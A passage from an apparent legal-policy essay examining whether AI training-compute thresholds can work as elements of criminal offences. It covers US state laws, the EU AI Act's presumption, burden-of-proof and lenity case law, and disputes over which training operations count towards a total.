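California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that combine a compute threshold with civil penalties. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act originally allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul cut these to $1 million and $3 million and brought the law closer to California's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California's deadline depends on the incident's severity. The American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three laws shows that Illinois's SB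 315 follows the same general design.

S. 2938, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would go further by barring developers from releasing models until they join a Department of Energy testing programme, but it too relies on fines.

| Law or bill | Figure | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Civil, up to $1 million per violation |
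| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Civil, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | 10^26 operations | Join federal testing before release | At least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations | Publish, report, undergo audits, obey emergency orders | Civil, up to $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for breaking an order; up to 10 years in prison if wilful |
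| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Notify, evaluate, report incidents | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Because the state penalties are civil, a court can impose them without proof beyond reasonable doubt of the training-compute total. The FRONTIER Act would also use civil penalties at the federal level, while displacing much of the state law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names all three state statutes as targets of the Act's preemption clause.

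### The European presumption

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the provider can rebut this with evidence that its model, exceptionally, poses no such risk because of its particular characteristics. If the European Commission is not persuaded, the extra duties still apply.

A criminal statute that adopted this compromise would probably be unconstitutional in the United States. It would make it a crime to train, without permission, a model that poses systemic risk, presume that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk, and let the developer show otherwise.

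The leading case is *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979). David Sandstrom admitted killing a woman but denied doing so purposely or knowingly, as the charge required. The judge told the jury that "the law presumes that a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed his conviction. Jurors could have thought that they had to find intent once they knew he had acted voluntarily, or that Sandstrom had to disprove intent. Either way, the prosecution would not have had to prove an element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt. Systemic risk is an element in the imagined AI statute, so a rule that made the developer disprove it would have the same defect.

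A weaker presumption, one that jurors may reject, might survive. In *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen* (1979), police stopped a car carrying three men and a 16-year-old girl and saw two large handguns in her open handbag. New York law let a jury infer that everyone in a car possessed any gun found in it, and the jury convicted all four. The three men challenged their convictions, but the Supreme Court ruled against them five to four because the jury was free to reject the inference and the facts of the case made possession more likely than not. A judge could tell jurors that they may, but need not, infer systemic risk from a compute total above 10^25. The prosecution would still have to show that the inference was sound for the model in question and prove its case beyond reasonable doubt on all the evidence. It would therefore need experts on the model's dangers, which the compute figure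 was supposed to make unnecessary.

European human rights law is more flexible. Amosi Salabiaku collected a locked trunk at a Paris airport that turned out to contain 10 kilograms of cannabis. French customs law presumed that a person in possession of prohibited goods was responsible for smuggling them, and the courts fined him. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation. It held that states may use presumptions in criminal law within reasonable limits that take account of what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence. The House of Lords applied similar reasoning in *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004) when it upheld a drink-driving rule that required a person in charge of a car while over the alcohol limit to prove that there was no likelihood of driving it. A European legislature might therefore be able to defend a rebuttable compute presumption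 for a minor offence. One that could lead to 20 years in prison would be harder to defend, particularly as only the most sophisticated laboratories can produce good evidence that a model is safe.

The US Congress probably could not make developers disprove systemic risk if risk were an element of the crime. Oddly, it could adopt a harsher rule that prohibits all unlicensed training above 10^25 operations, whatever the risk, and then soften it with a defence for developers who prove that their models are harmless. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court let a state make a murder defendant prove extreme emotional disturbance, because the prosecution still had to prove every element of murder. Developers would carry much the same burden as if they had to disprove systemic risk, but the prosecution would have to prove only that they trained above the threshold without a licence.

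### Whether compute tracks danger

The case so far rests on the assumption that training compute is at least good enough for deciding which developers to regulate. Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, disputed this in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Cohere's summary for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), identifies two assumptions behind thresholds and finds both unreliable: that more compute makes a model more capable, and that more capability makes it more dangerous. Developers can improve a model with cleaner data, better architecture or further training that uses little compute. The danger also depends on things other than capability, such as the developer's safeguards. Cohere contrasts compute with birth weight, for which doctors can rely on a threshold because they have good evidence linking birth weight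 directly to harm.

Some small models outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B did better than Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi released seven months earlier with more than 20 times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The gap in training compute was smaller, because Meta trained its model on about four times as much text. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 operations and Falcon 180B about 3.8 × 10^24, so the better model used about a fifth of the compute. A criminal statute with a threshold of 10^24 operations would have covered the training of Falcon 180B but not that of Llama 3 8B.

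Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker pays too little attention to thresholds' role as an initial filter, whose mistakes regulators can correct later. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, adds that the most capable language models have consistently been among those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in such models first. Both points are persuasive as a defence of testing and reporting rules, but they don't justify making a threshold an element of an offence. A general tendency among models helps an official decide which of them to inspect, but it doesn't establish whether the particular model before a court was dangerous.

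Hooker's examples also raise a problem for section 8. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could not suspend a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, even if it posed an imminent catastrophe, unless it derived from a model already under an order. However, Cohere's recommendations are milder than its criticisms. It suggests that governments supplement compute with other measures, update thresholds over time and define more clearly how to count operations, but it doesn't call for abolishing thresholds.

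### How many models a threshold would cover

A fixed threshold also covers more developers each year, because the largest training runs keep growing and the cost of a given amount of compute falls. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 operations in April 2025 and two above 10^26. They projected the total compute that developers would use, then divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. Their median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26, with 90 per cent intervals of 103 to 306 and 45 to 148. They relied on a database of notable models, so the true numbers could be higher. A crime that applied to a handful of companies when Congress created it could apply to dozens a few years later, even if the statute stayed the same.

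Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, with little growth. That may suit a regulator who wants to concentrate on the leading laboratories. It would work badly as an offence element, because developers would have to know how much compute their largest competitor had used, which companies often keep secret. The FRONTIER Act instead lets an official raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation, but not lower it, after reviewing it at least every two years. A regulatory change therefore could not bring anyone new within the act, but the official also could not extend the act to models trained with less compute if better algorithms gave them dangerous abilities.

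David Sacks's main objection to a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress was that its fixed threshold would cover more companies over time. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote in October that the threshold of 10^25 operations would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes reported that he repeated the criticism on 30 November, arguing that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

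Sacks is right that 10^25 is now far below the frontier, but the complaint about start-ups is weaker if the bill keeps the conditions in Anthropic's policy framework. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering only developers that exceed 10^25 operations and also either have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Few start-ups spend that much on research. The company's head of federal affairs, quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), described the draft as a translation of that framework into legislative language.

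The draft also handles dangerous models differently from section 8. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Hashim and other safety advocates think this would make it too hard to stop a dangerous model, and Mowshowitz argues that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. But the slower procedure has an advantage for a later prosecution, because a developer who defied the court's order could be punished for contempt, and an independent judge would already have heard the dispute over the model.

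### Other ways to identify dangerous models

Critics who consider compute a poor measure need to offer a better one. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a model's tested capabilities, or a direct estimate of its risk, would track danger more closely, but they argue that these are much harder to measure, especially before training is complete. That difficulty matters even more in a criminal court, although it doesn't apply equally to every alternative.

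A company's size is easy to prove, but it doesn't show what its employees did wrong. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends applying frontier AI rules to companies according to features such as their annual spending on AI research or computing. Accountants already audit figures like these, and a company knows roughly what its own will be before it starts a project. The FRONTIER Act uses a similar test for its stricter duties, which apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill from July 2026, uses a test based partly on the cost of training the model. Size can sensibly determine who owes a duty, but it would be a strange central element of a crime. A size test would also miss a small group that trained something dangerous cheaply.

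Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators are concerned about. Anthropic suggests that regulators may eventually need a threshold based on what models can do, as the compute needed to train a dangerous one falls. But prosecutors would struggle to prove that a model had crossed such a threshold. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model might therefore fail a test of weapons knowledge when its developer runs it, then pass once someone has fine-tuned the model or given it better tools. The defence and the prosecution could then show the jury conflicting results for the same model. Transformer also objects that, without an initial filter, every developer would have to run expensive safety tests on every model, including thousands that give no reason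 for concern.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigns to each correct token. For a passage of N tokens, with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is:

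perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, the same as if it were choosing at random among eight equally likely tokens. Better predictors have lower perplexity.

Perplexity has one advantage over compute as evidence. Investigators who seized a model could run the test and get nearly the same result each time, even if the company had destroyed its training records. A statute would have to specify the passage, keep it out of the training data and adjust for differences in how models divide text into tokens, but those are manageable drafting problems.

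Deliberate evasion is a more serious problem. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. He also warned that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. Such training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could even fine-tune a model to predict the test passage badly while leaving its other abilities largely intact. The developer cannot reduce the number of operations it has already performed, although it may be able to hide or dispute them.

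## Which operations count towards the total

A developer that hides nothing can still dispute its total, because two experts with the same complete logs can reach totals on opposite sides of 10^26 operations by following different published counting rules.

### The standard estimate

A dense language model uses all of its parameters on every token. For such a model, engineers usually estimate training compute as:

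operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its July guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token, added up over two passes through the model. The forward pass predicts the next token. It multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass traces the prediction error back through the model's layers and calculates a correction for each parameter. Each of those two tasks takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four operations.

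Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is 4 per cent below 10^26. The company then uses another 5 × 10^24 operations on post-training, which covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other training after the first large run. Together, the two stages use 1.01 × 10^26 operations. If it is a crime to exceed 10^26 without a licence, an unlicensed company's guilt depends on whether post-training counts.

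The factor of 6 counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations, although AI chips usually perform them together in a single multiply-accumulate step. Counting that step as one operation would halve the estimate to 4.8 × 10^25. A technical note in the January 2025 US export control rule on AI chips, available on GovInfo, counts each such step as two operations. California's SB 53 has no such note, but a court would probably adopt the same convention because chip makers use it in their data sheets.

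The formula also leaves out some operations, usually most of all those in attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes more operations as the training passages get longer. If the model represents each token with 16,384 numbers and trains on passages of 8,192 tokens, attention adds roughly 4 per cent, which would bring the example to almost exactly 10^26 before any post-training. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5 per cent. This is sensible for a report to a regulator, but a criminal statute would have to specify whether its threshold refers to the operations actually performed or to the result of the formula.

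### Post-training

Post-training used to take too little compute to matter much. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pre-training, the first large training run, made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Erben, Negele and colleagues describe how post-training's share has grown in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They estimate that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training it. DeepSeek spent about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on post-training.

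More defendants can dispute their totals when post-training takes a larger share of the operations. If it takes 1 per cent of the total, whether it counts matters only for models whose pre-training used between 9.9 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. If it takes 20 per cent, that range widens to between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26.

The company in the example would lose under SB 53, because the definition reproduced by Counsel Stack counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. A defence lawyer could argue that the words "other material" mean that fine-tuning counts only if it is material. That argument would be weak here, because 5 × 10^24 operations is about 16 times the usual estimate for training GPT-3.

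The European Commission reaches the same result by a broader rule. Under its guidelines, providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, especially any that directly contributes to changing its parameters. The American export control on model weights also covered later training such as fine-tuning, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. Executive Order 14110, by contrast, set its threshold without mentioning fine-tuning. If an offence used similar wording, a prosecutor could argue that fine-tuning is training in the ordinary sense of the word. The defence could answer that California's legislature thought it needed to add a clause on the point in SB 53. The prosecutor probably has the better argument, but would not need it under a statute with such a clause.

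The FRONTIER Act has almost the same clause, but it replaces "other material modifications" with "other substantial modification". Elsewhere the bill defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed", such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. That definition suits the bill's disclosure rules but makes little sense in a rule for counting training compute. Suppose the company continues pre-training on 2 trillion new tokens, which adds 4.8 × 10^24 operations. If this is neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning, it counts only if it is a substantial modification or part of the original run, and the company could plausibly deny both. The bill directs an official to write regulations on what qualifies as a substantial modification, which may help, but they would have to stay within the statutory definition.

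Whether to count safety training is also disputed. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would exempt activities done only to reduce risks to society. If the company's post-training only taught the model to refuse dangerous requests, its total would stay at 9.6 × 10^25. The exemption removes a reason to cut back on safety work, but Erben and colleagues warn against exemptions of this kind because safety techniques can also improve capabilities, and safety work is often hard to distinguish from capabilities work. In a criminal trial, the exemption would also make the total depend on the company's purpose, so jurors would have to decide why engineers ran a particular round of training before they could add up the operations.

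Erben and colleagues would let developers leave techniques out of detailed tracking if these together take less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks for them to be counted. Post-training is about 5 per cent of the total in the example, so the company might be above or below the threshold depending on whether the regulator had asked. A regulator could work with that rule, but whether a company is guilty of an offence should not depend on a request made after the training has finished.

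### Failed runs and small experiments

Large training runs are often interrupted. Meta's engineers recorded 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, though productive training still took up more than 90 per cent of the time. After a crash, engineers restart from the last saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and repeat any work done since. If the company in the example had to repeat 5 per cent of its main run, its chips would have performed 1.008 × 10^26 operations before post-training, but only 9.6 × 10^25 of them would have contributed to the final model.

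The Frontier Model Forum would leave out discarded versions and branches because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues agree and count only the final training run. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* objects to this exclusion and would count all the compute a project uses. The European Commission's guidelines have no specific rule for a crash followed by a restart, but the lost work probably wouldn't count under their general rule because it added nothing to the model's capabilities.

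SB 53 can reasonably be read either to include or to exclude work lost in a crash. It refers to computing "for the original training run", and the lost work was arguably done for that run. But it also defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, which could mean only the steps that produced the finished weights.

Companies also run many small experiments before they commit to a large model, for example to compare two data mixtures. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used more compute in 2024 on research and experiments than on the final training runs of the models it released. Counting experiments could therefore more than double some totals. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would include them, while the European Commission excludes exploratory research whose only benefit is what people learn from it.

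The Commission's exclusion no longer applies when a company directly reuses an experiment's results. If engineers start the main model from weights trained in an experiment, the guidelines count the compute used to train those weights. Whether an experiment counts may therefore depend on what the company does with it months later. Under a criminal statute with the same rule, reusing old weights could push a company over the threshold with little new training.

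SB 53 has no rule on experiments. It refers to the computing used to train a particular model, which suggests that experiments on other models don't count. A court would probably read it that way even without resolving doubts in the defendant's favour.

### Synthetic data

Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, known as synthetic data. Producing it requires only forward passes, so it takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Suppose the company uses an existing model with 400 billion parameters to write 6 trillion tokens, then keeps the best tenth for training. Writing all the text takes 4.8 × 10^24 operations, and the part the company keeps accounts for a tenth of that. Before post-training, the company's total is 1.008 × 10^26 if the rejected text counts and about 9.65 × 10^25 if it doesn't.

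The European Commission would count all the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. For example, a developer that generates 100 samples and selects the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best 10. But the Commission's guidelines also exclude failed experiments in synthetic data generation if the developer discards the results. If a company produced 6 trillion tokens in ten batches and discarded nine, it could call those nine failed experiments, while a prosecutor could call them the rejected part of one dataset. The guidelines don't contain a test that clearly separates the two.

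The exception for public data exists because a developer that collects text from the internet may be unable to tell which parts a model wrote. The exception also lets a company reduce its total by publishing a dataset, although publication doesn't change what the model learned. A criminal statute that used this exception would need to specify when the data had to be public.

Erben and colleagues would instead exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, partly because companies that make such data themselves would otherwise be worse off than companies that buy it. They acknowledge that recital 111 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. They would still count the compute used to generate data that depends on the current state of the model in training, because that data has little value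 for training a different model.

Erben and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind trained through games against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. A total that left out generating the games would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute. Reinforcement learning for language models is similar, since a model writes many attempted answers and then learns from their scores.

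SB 53 covers computing "for" reinforcement learning, which probably includes the attempts. It is less clear whether it includes computing used to write data before the original run. According to Faegre Drinker's summary, the American export control excluded the "collection and curation" of training data, but writing 6 trillion new tokens is not obviously either. A related dispute in distillation is whether to count the compute used to train a stronger teacher model. The European Commission excludes it.

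### Recomputed values and unused parameters

The forward pass produces intermediate values that the backward pass uses. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so engineers often discard some and recalculate them later. If the software repeats the entire forward pass, it performs about eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six. The main run in the example would then take 1.28 × 10^26 operations rather than 9.6 × 10^25, but the resulting model would be essentially the same.

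The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum exclude recomputed values for that reason. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would include them. SB 53 doesn't mention them, and including them could change the total by far more than the 5 per cent at stake over post-training. The chips performed the extra operations to train the model, so the ordinary meaning of the words favours the prosecution. But the common method of estimating training compute leaves these operations out, and an engineer who applied it in good faith would report a total below the threshold.

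Sparse models raise the opposite problem because they use only some of their parameters for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many specialised parts. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 400 billion of them for each token, and is trained on 40 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9.6 × 10^25 operations if it uses only the active parameters, and 4.8 × 10^26 if it uses them all. Erben and colleagues count only active parameters. This is also the natural reading of a statute that counts operations, because the model performs no operations with inactive parameters.

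Multiplications by zero are harder to classify. Some chips can skip them if the zeros follow a regular pattern, while others carry them out. Erben and colleagues count only operations on non-zero parameters, but *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* includes multiplications by zero. If the total were the number of operations the hardware actually performed, two companies could train identical models and have different totals because one had newer chips.

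Developers sometimes fine-tune a model by changing only a small number of its parameters and leaving the rest frozen. Training still passes each token and each error signal through the frozen parameters, so Erben and colleagues count four operations per token for each frozen parameter instead of six. A company that changed 1 per cent of a model's parameters therefore could not claim to have used only 1 per cent of the usual compute.

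### Low-precision and integer arithmetic

Computers can store a number in 32 bits, 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer. Shorter numbers are less precise, but halving the length typically lets a chip perform twice as many operations per second. The European Commission, the Frontier Model Forum and Erben and colleagues all count each operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues reason that two models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well, even if one used 16-bit numbers and the other 32-bit.

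The American controls on chips take precision into account. Under the technical notes on GovInfo, a chip's performance score is the number of operations it performs per second multiplied by their length in bits, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. If a court borrowed that method and used 16-bit arithmetic as the standard, a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 8-bit operations would count as 6 × 10^25. A court would have little reason to borrow the method, because the controls measure the speed of chips rather than the amount of training, but a defence expert could point out that the government already weights operations by length in these controls.

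SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act cover "integer or floating-point operations", so a company can't avoid their thresholds by training with integers. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold in floating-point operations alone. The guidelines count all operations equally "independently of floating-point precision", which doesn't clearly extend the rule to integers. If a criminal statute used the AI Act's wording, a defendant who had trained a model mainly with integer operations would have a strong argument that most of the operations didn't count.

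Some experimental models, such as BitNet, replace most multiplications with simpler additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for such models, which would reduce the main run in the example to about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. They derive this figure from a comparison of energy use, not a count of operations. Additions would still be operations even if they replaced every multiplication, so a court applying a threshold based on operations should reject the lower figure.

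The main differences can be set out side by side.

| Item | SB 53 | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Counts | Counts | Counts, but small amounts may go untracked | Counts, except safety-only work |
| Discarded branches | No specific rule | Not if people only learn from them | Don't count | Count |
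| Small experiments | No specific rule | Not if people only learn from them | Don't count | Count |
| Private synthetic data | No specific rule | Counts, including rejected samples | Doesn't count if other models could reuse it | Counts |
| Recomputed values | No specific rule | Don't count | Absent from the formula | Count |
| Multiplications by zero | No specific rule | No specific rule | Don't count | Count |

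### Lenity

Under the rule of lenity, American courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The U.S. Supreme Court usually reasons that people deserve fair warning of what is criminal and that legislatures rather than judges should define crimes. Other legal systems have similar principles. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, requires judges to interpret an ambiguous definition of a crime in favour of the accused.

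*United States v. Santos* (2008) shows how lenity can decide what belongs in a total. Efrain Santos ran an illegal lottery in Indiana and used some of the money from bets to pay winners and the people who collected the bets. Prosecutors charged him with money laundering, which required a transaction involving the "proceeds" of illegal gambling. Congress had not defined the word. The payments were laundering if it meant all the money that came in, but ordinary business expenses if it meant profits. Four justices thought both meanings were reasonable, so they applied lenity and read the word as profits. Justice Stevens supplied the fifth vote for Santos on narrower grounds. In 2009 Congress settled the question for later defendants by amending the law to include gross receipts.

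A compute statute that doesn't mention recomputed values or restarted runs would create the same kind of dispute between a gross and a net total. But lenity would not help the defendant on every item. Courts turn to it only after considering the statute's words, structure and purpose, and several decisions require a "grievous" ambiguity. Experts' use of different counting methods isn't enough. A court would probably include fine-tuning, because it is plainly a form of training, and exclude small experiments on other models. Lenity is most likely to matter for recomputed values, work lost in a crash and synthetic data written before the main run.

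In *Chapman v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court rejected a lenity argument and measured LSD by its gross weight. Richard Chapman and two others had sold 1,000 doses on blotter paper, which weighed 5.7 grams with the paper and about 50 milligrams without it. Federal law set a five-year minimum sentence for 1 gram or more of a "mixture or substance" containing LSD. The Court held, seven to two, that the paper counted because the drug had soaked into it and formed a mixture in the ordinary sense. It also noted that Congress had set separate weights for some other drugs in pure form, but not for LSD. Justice Stevens objected in dissent that the sentence would depend on the weight of whatever carried the drug.

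Recomputed values resemble the blotter paper in *Chapman*, since they raise the total without making the model more powerful. A prosecutor could cite that case to argue that a statute referring to all operations used in training includes them, even if the result seems arbitrary. The defence could reply that a number of operations is a technical measure. In *Corning Glass Works v. Brennan* (1974), a case about equal pay, the Supreme Court read the phrase "working conditions" in its specialist sense because Congress had taken it from the language of industrial relations. If AI engineers normally leave recomputed values out of training compute, a court could likewise adopt their usage. *Chapman* gives the prosecution a respectable argument, but Congress had told the courts to weigh the mixture, and a statute that gives only a number of operations leaves more room for doubt.

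### Guidance and regulations

A regulator can easily fill a gap in a reporting law by publishing guidance, for example when developers disagree about whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts towards the total. The European Commission has done this, and says its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves.

Informal guidance has much less force in a criminal case. In *Abramski v. United States* (2014), which concerned a false statement on a gun-purchase form, the Supreme Court declined to give weight to the firearms bureau's reading of the statute because courts, not the government, interpret criminal laws. If a compute offence left it unclear whether recomputed values count towards the total, an official notice that they do would not settle the question. The ambiguity might therefore defeat a prosecution, even if a regulator could resolve it within a week for regulatory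 purposes.

Guidance may also fail to narrow a statute that a court has already interpreted. After *Chapman*, the US Sentencing Commission adopted a standard weight of 0.4 milligrams for each dose of LSD in its sentencing guidelines. On that basis, Chapman's 1,000 doses would have weighed only 0.4 grams. But in *Neal v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that judges still had to include the paper's weight when applying the statutory minimum. Similarly, if a court had held that a compute offence covered recomputed values, an official counting guide that excluded them could not override that ruling.

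Congress can avoid this by authorising an official to make binding regulations. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily add drugs to the list of controlled substances, and so make it a crime to manufacture or sell them. A statute could likewise set the threshold and let a regulator specify the counting method within statutory limits. The regulation would have to be in force before the conduct it made criminal.

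### Settling the count before trial

The simplest improvement is a complete definition. SB 53 lists what the total "shall include", which leaves room to argue about whether other operations count. A criminal statute could provide that training compute "means" the operations on its list and no others. The list might cover the forward and backward passes used to produce the final model's parameters, in both pre-training and post-training, and the model's generation of answers for its own reinforcement learning. Experiments, abandoned branches and recomputed values would not count.

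A narrow list of operations would leave out some compute that makes a model more capable, including much of the compute used to generate synthetic data. The broad rule in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would leave out less and give developers fewer ways to avoid counting compute by relabelling work. But it would require another rule for dividing shared compute, since one set of experiments may help a company design three different models. The narrow list is better for a criminal offence because prosecutors could connect every operation in the total to the model named in the charge. If legislators worry that too many models will fall below the threshold, they can lower it.

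The statute also needs a few counting rules, which would fit in a short schedule. They should define a multiplication and an addition as two operations even if a chip combines them, include integer operations, and count operations equally at any numerical precision. They should also specify whether multiplications by zero count.

Legislators could define the offence by the formula itself, as 6 × active parameters × training tokens, plus 2 × active parameters × any tokens that the model generates for its own training. Attention, restarts and recomputed values would then be irrelevant. California made a similar change to its drink-driving law. It once defined the limit only by blood alcohol, so drivers who had taken breath tests could dispute the ratio used to convert the result. The legislature then added a limit based directly on breath. In *People v. Bransford* (1994), the California Supreme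 Court held that a driver charged under the new limit could no longer use evidence about the ratio. A compute formula would have a similar effect, although the legislature would need to update it for models with a different structure.

For methods that nobody foresaw, a developer could ask the regulator before training starts for a binding decision on which items count. It would submit an itemised estimate, as *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends for compute reports generally. The statute would have to make a favourable decision binding on prosecutors if the developer had described its plans accurately. It would also need a rule for runs already under way when the counting method changes. The FRONTIER Act delays any increase in its threshold until at least 180 days after publication and applies the increase only to later obligations. For a criminal offence,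 a stricter count should apply only to training that begins after the new rule takes effect.

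## Adding up separate training runs

A complete list of which operations count settles the total for one training run, but developers often build a model through several. Suppose a company uses 6 × 10^25 operations in one run and 5 × 10^25 in another. If the runs produced two unrelated models, both are below a threshold of 10^26. If the second run continued training the weights from the first, the company may have trained a single model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The total therefore depends on what the statute treats as one model. Erben and colleagues warn that a single model is getting harder to define, because developers keep updating their models and build new ones from parts of old ones.

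### Later training by the same developer

The clauses in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act that count "subsequent" fine-tuning and reinforcement learning set no time limit. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, releases it and then updates it each month with another 2 × 10^24, the total passes 10^26 during the sixth update. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) lead to the same result, because they treat everything a provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as development of the same model, even after release.

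Adding up compute is harder when training branches. The company might instead fine-tune one copy of its model for programming and another for medicine, using 6 × 10^24 operations on each. Each version has had 9.6 × 10^25 operations, but all the training together comes to 1.02 × 10^26. Both the Commission's broad idea of a model and the words "any subsequent fine-tuning" in the American texts could support the higher figure. But neither copy gained anything from the other's training, so a criminal statute would do better to include only the operations that led to a single set of weights, each counted once.

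In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose counting fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15 per cent of the compute used for the original model, whether in one round or in several added together. They wanted to separate ordinary fine-tuning, which thousands of people do, from retraining presented as fine-tuning.

The 15 per cent comes from a calculation based on an earlier experiment. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, in what became known as the Chinchilla study, and fitted a curve relating compute to prediction error. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate from its data that the error varies by about 1 per cent for random reasons, so an improvement has to reach about 2 per cent before anyone can be 95 per cent confident that it is real. On the curve they use, error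 falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. Reducing the error to 98 per cent of its old value therefore requires compute to grow by a factor of:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4 per cent, which they round up to 15.

The calculation shows when extra training detectably improves general prediction, but the DeepMind models were not fine-tuned. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a training method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute. The test also works badly near the threshold. A developer that started with 9.9 × 10^25 operations could add 14 per cent, to reach about 1.13 × 10^26, and none of the addition would count. One that started with 8.8 × 10^25 and added 15.5 per cent would be guilty at about 1.02 × 10^26.

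### Further training by a second company

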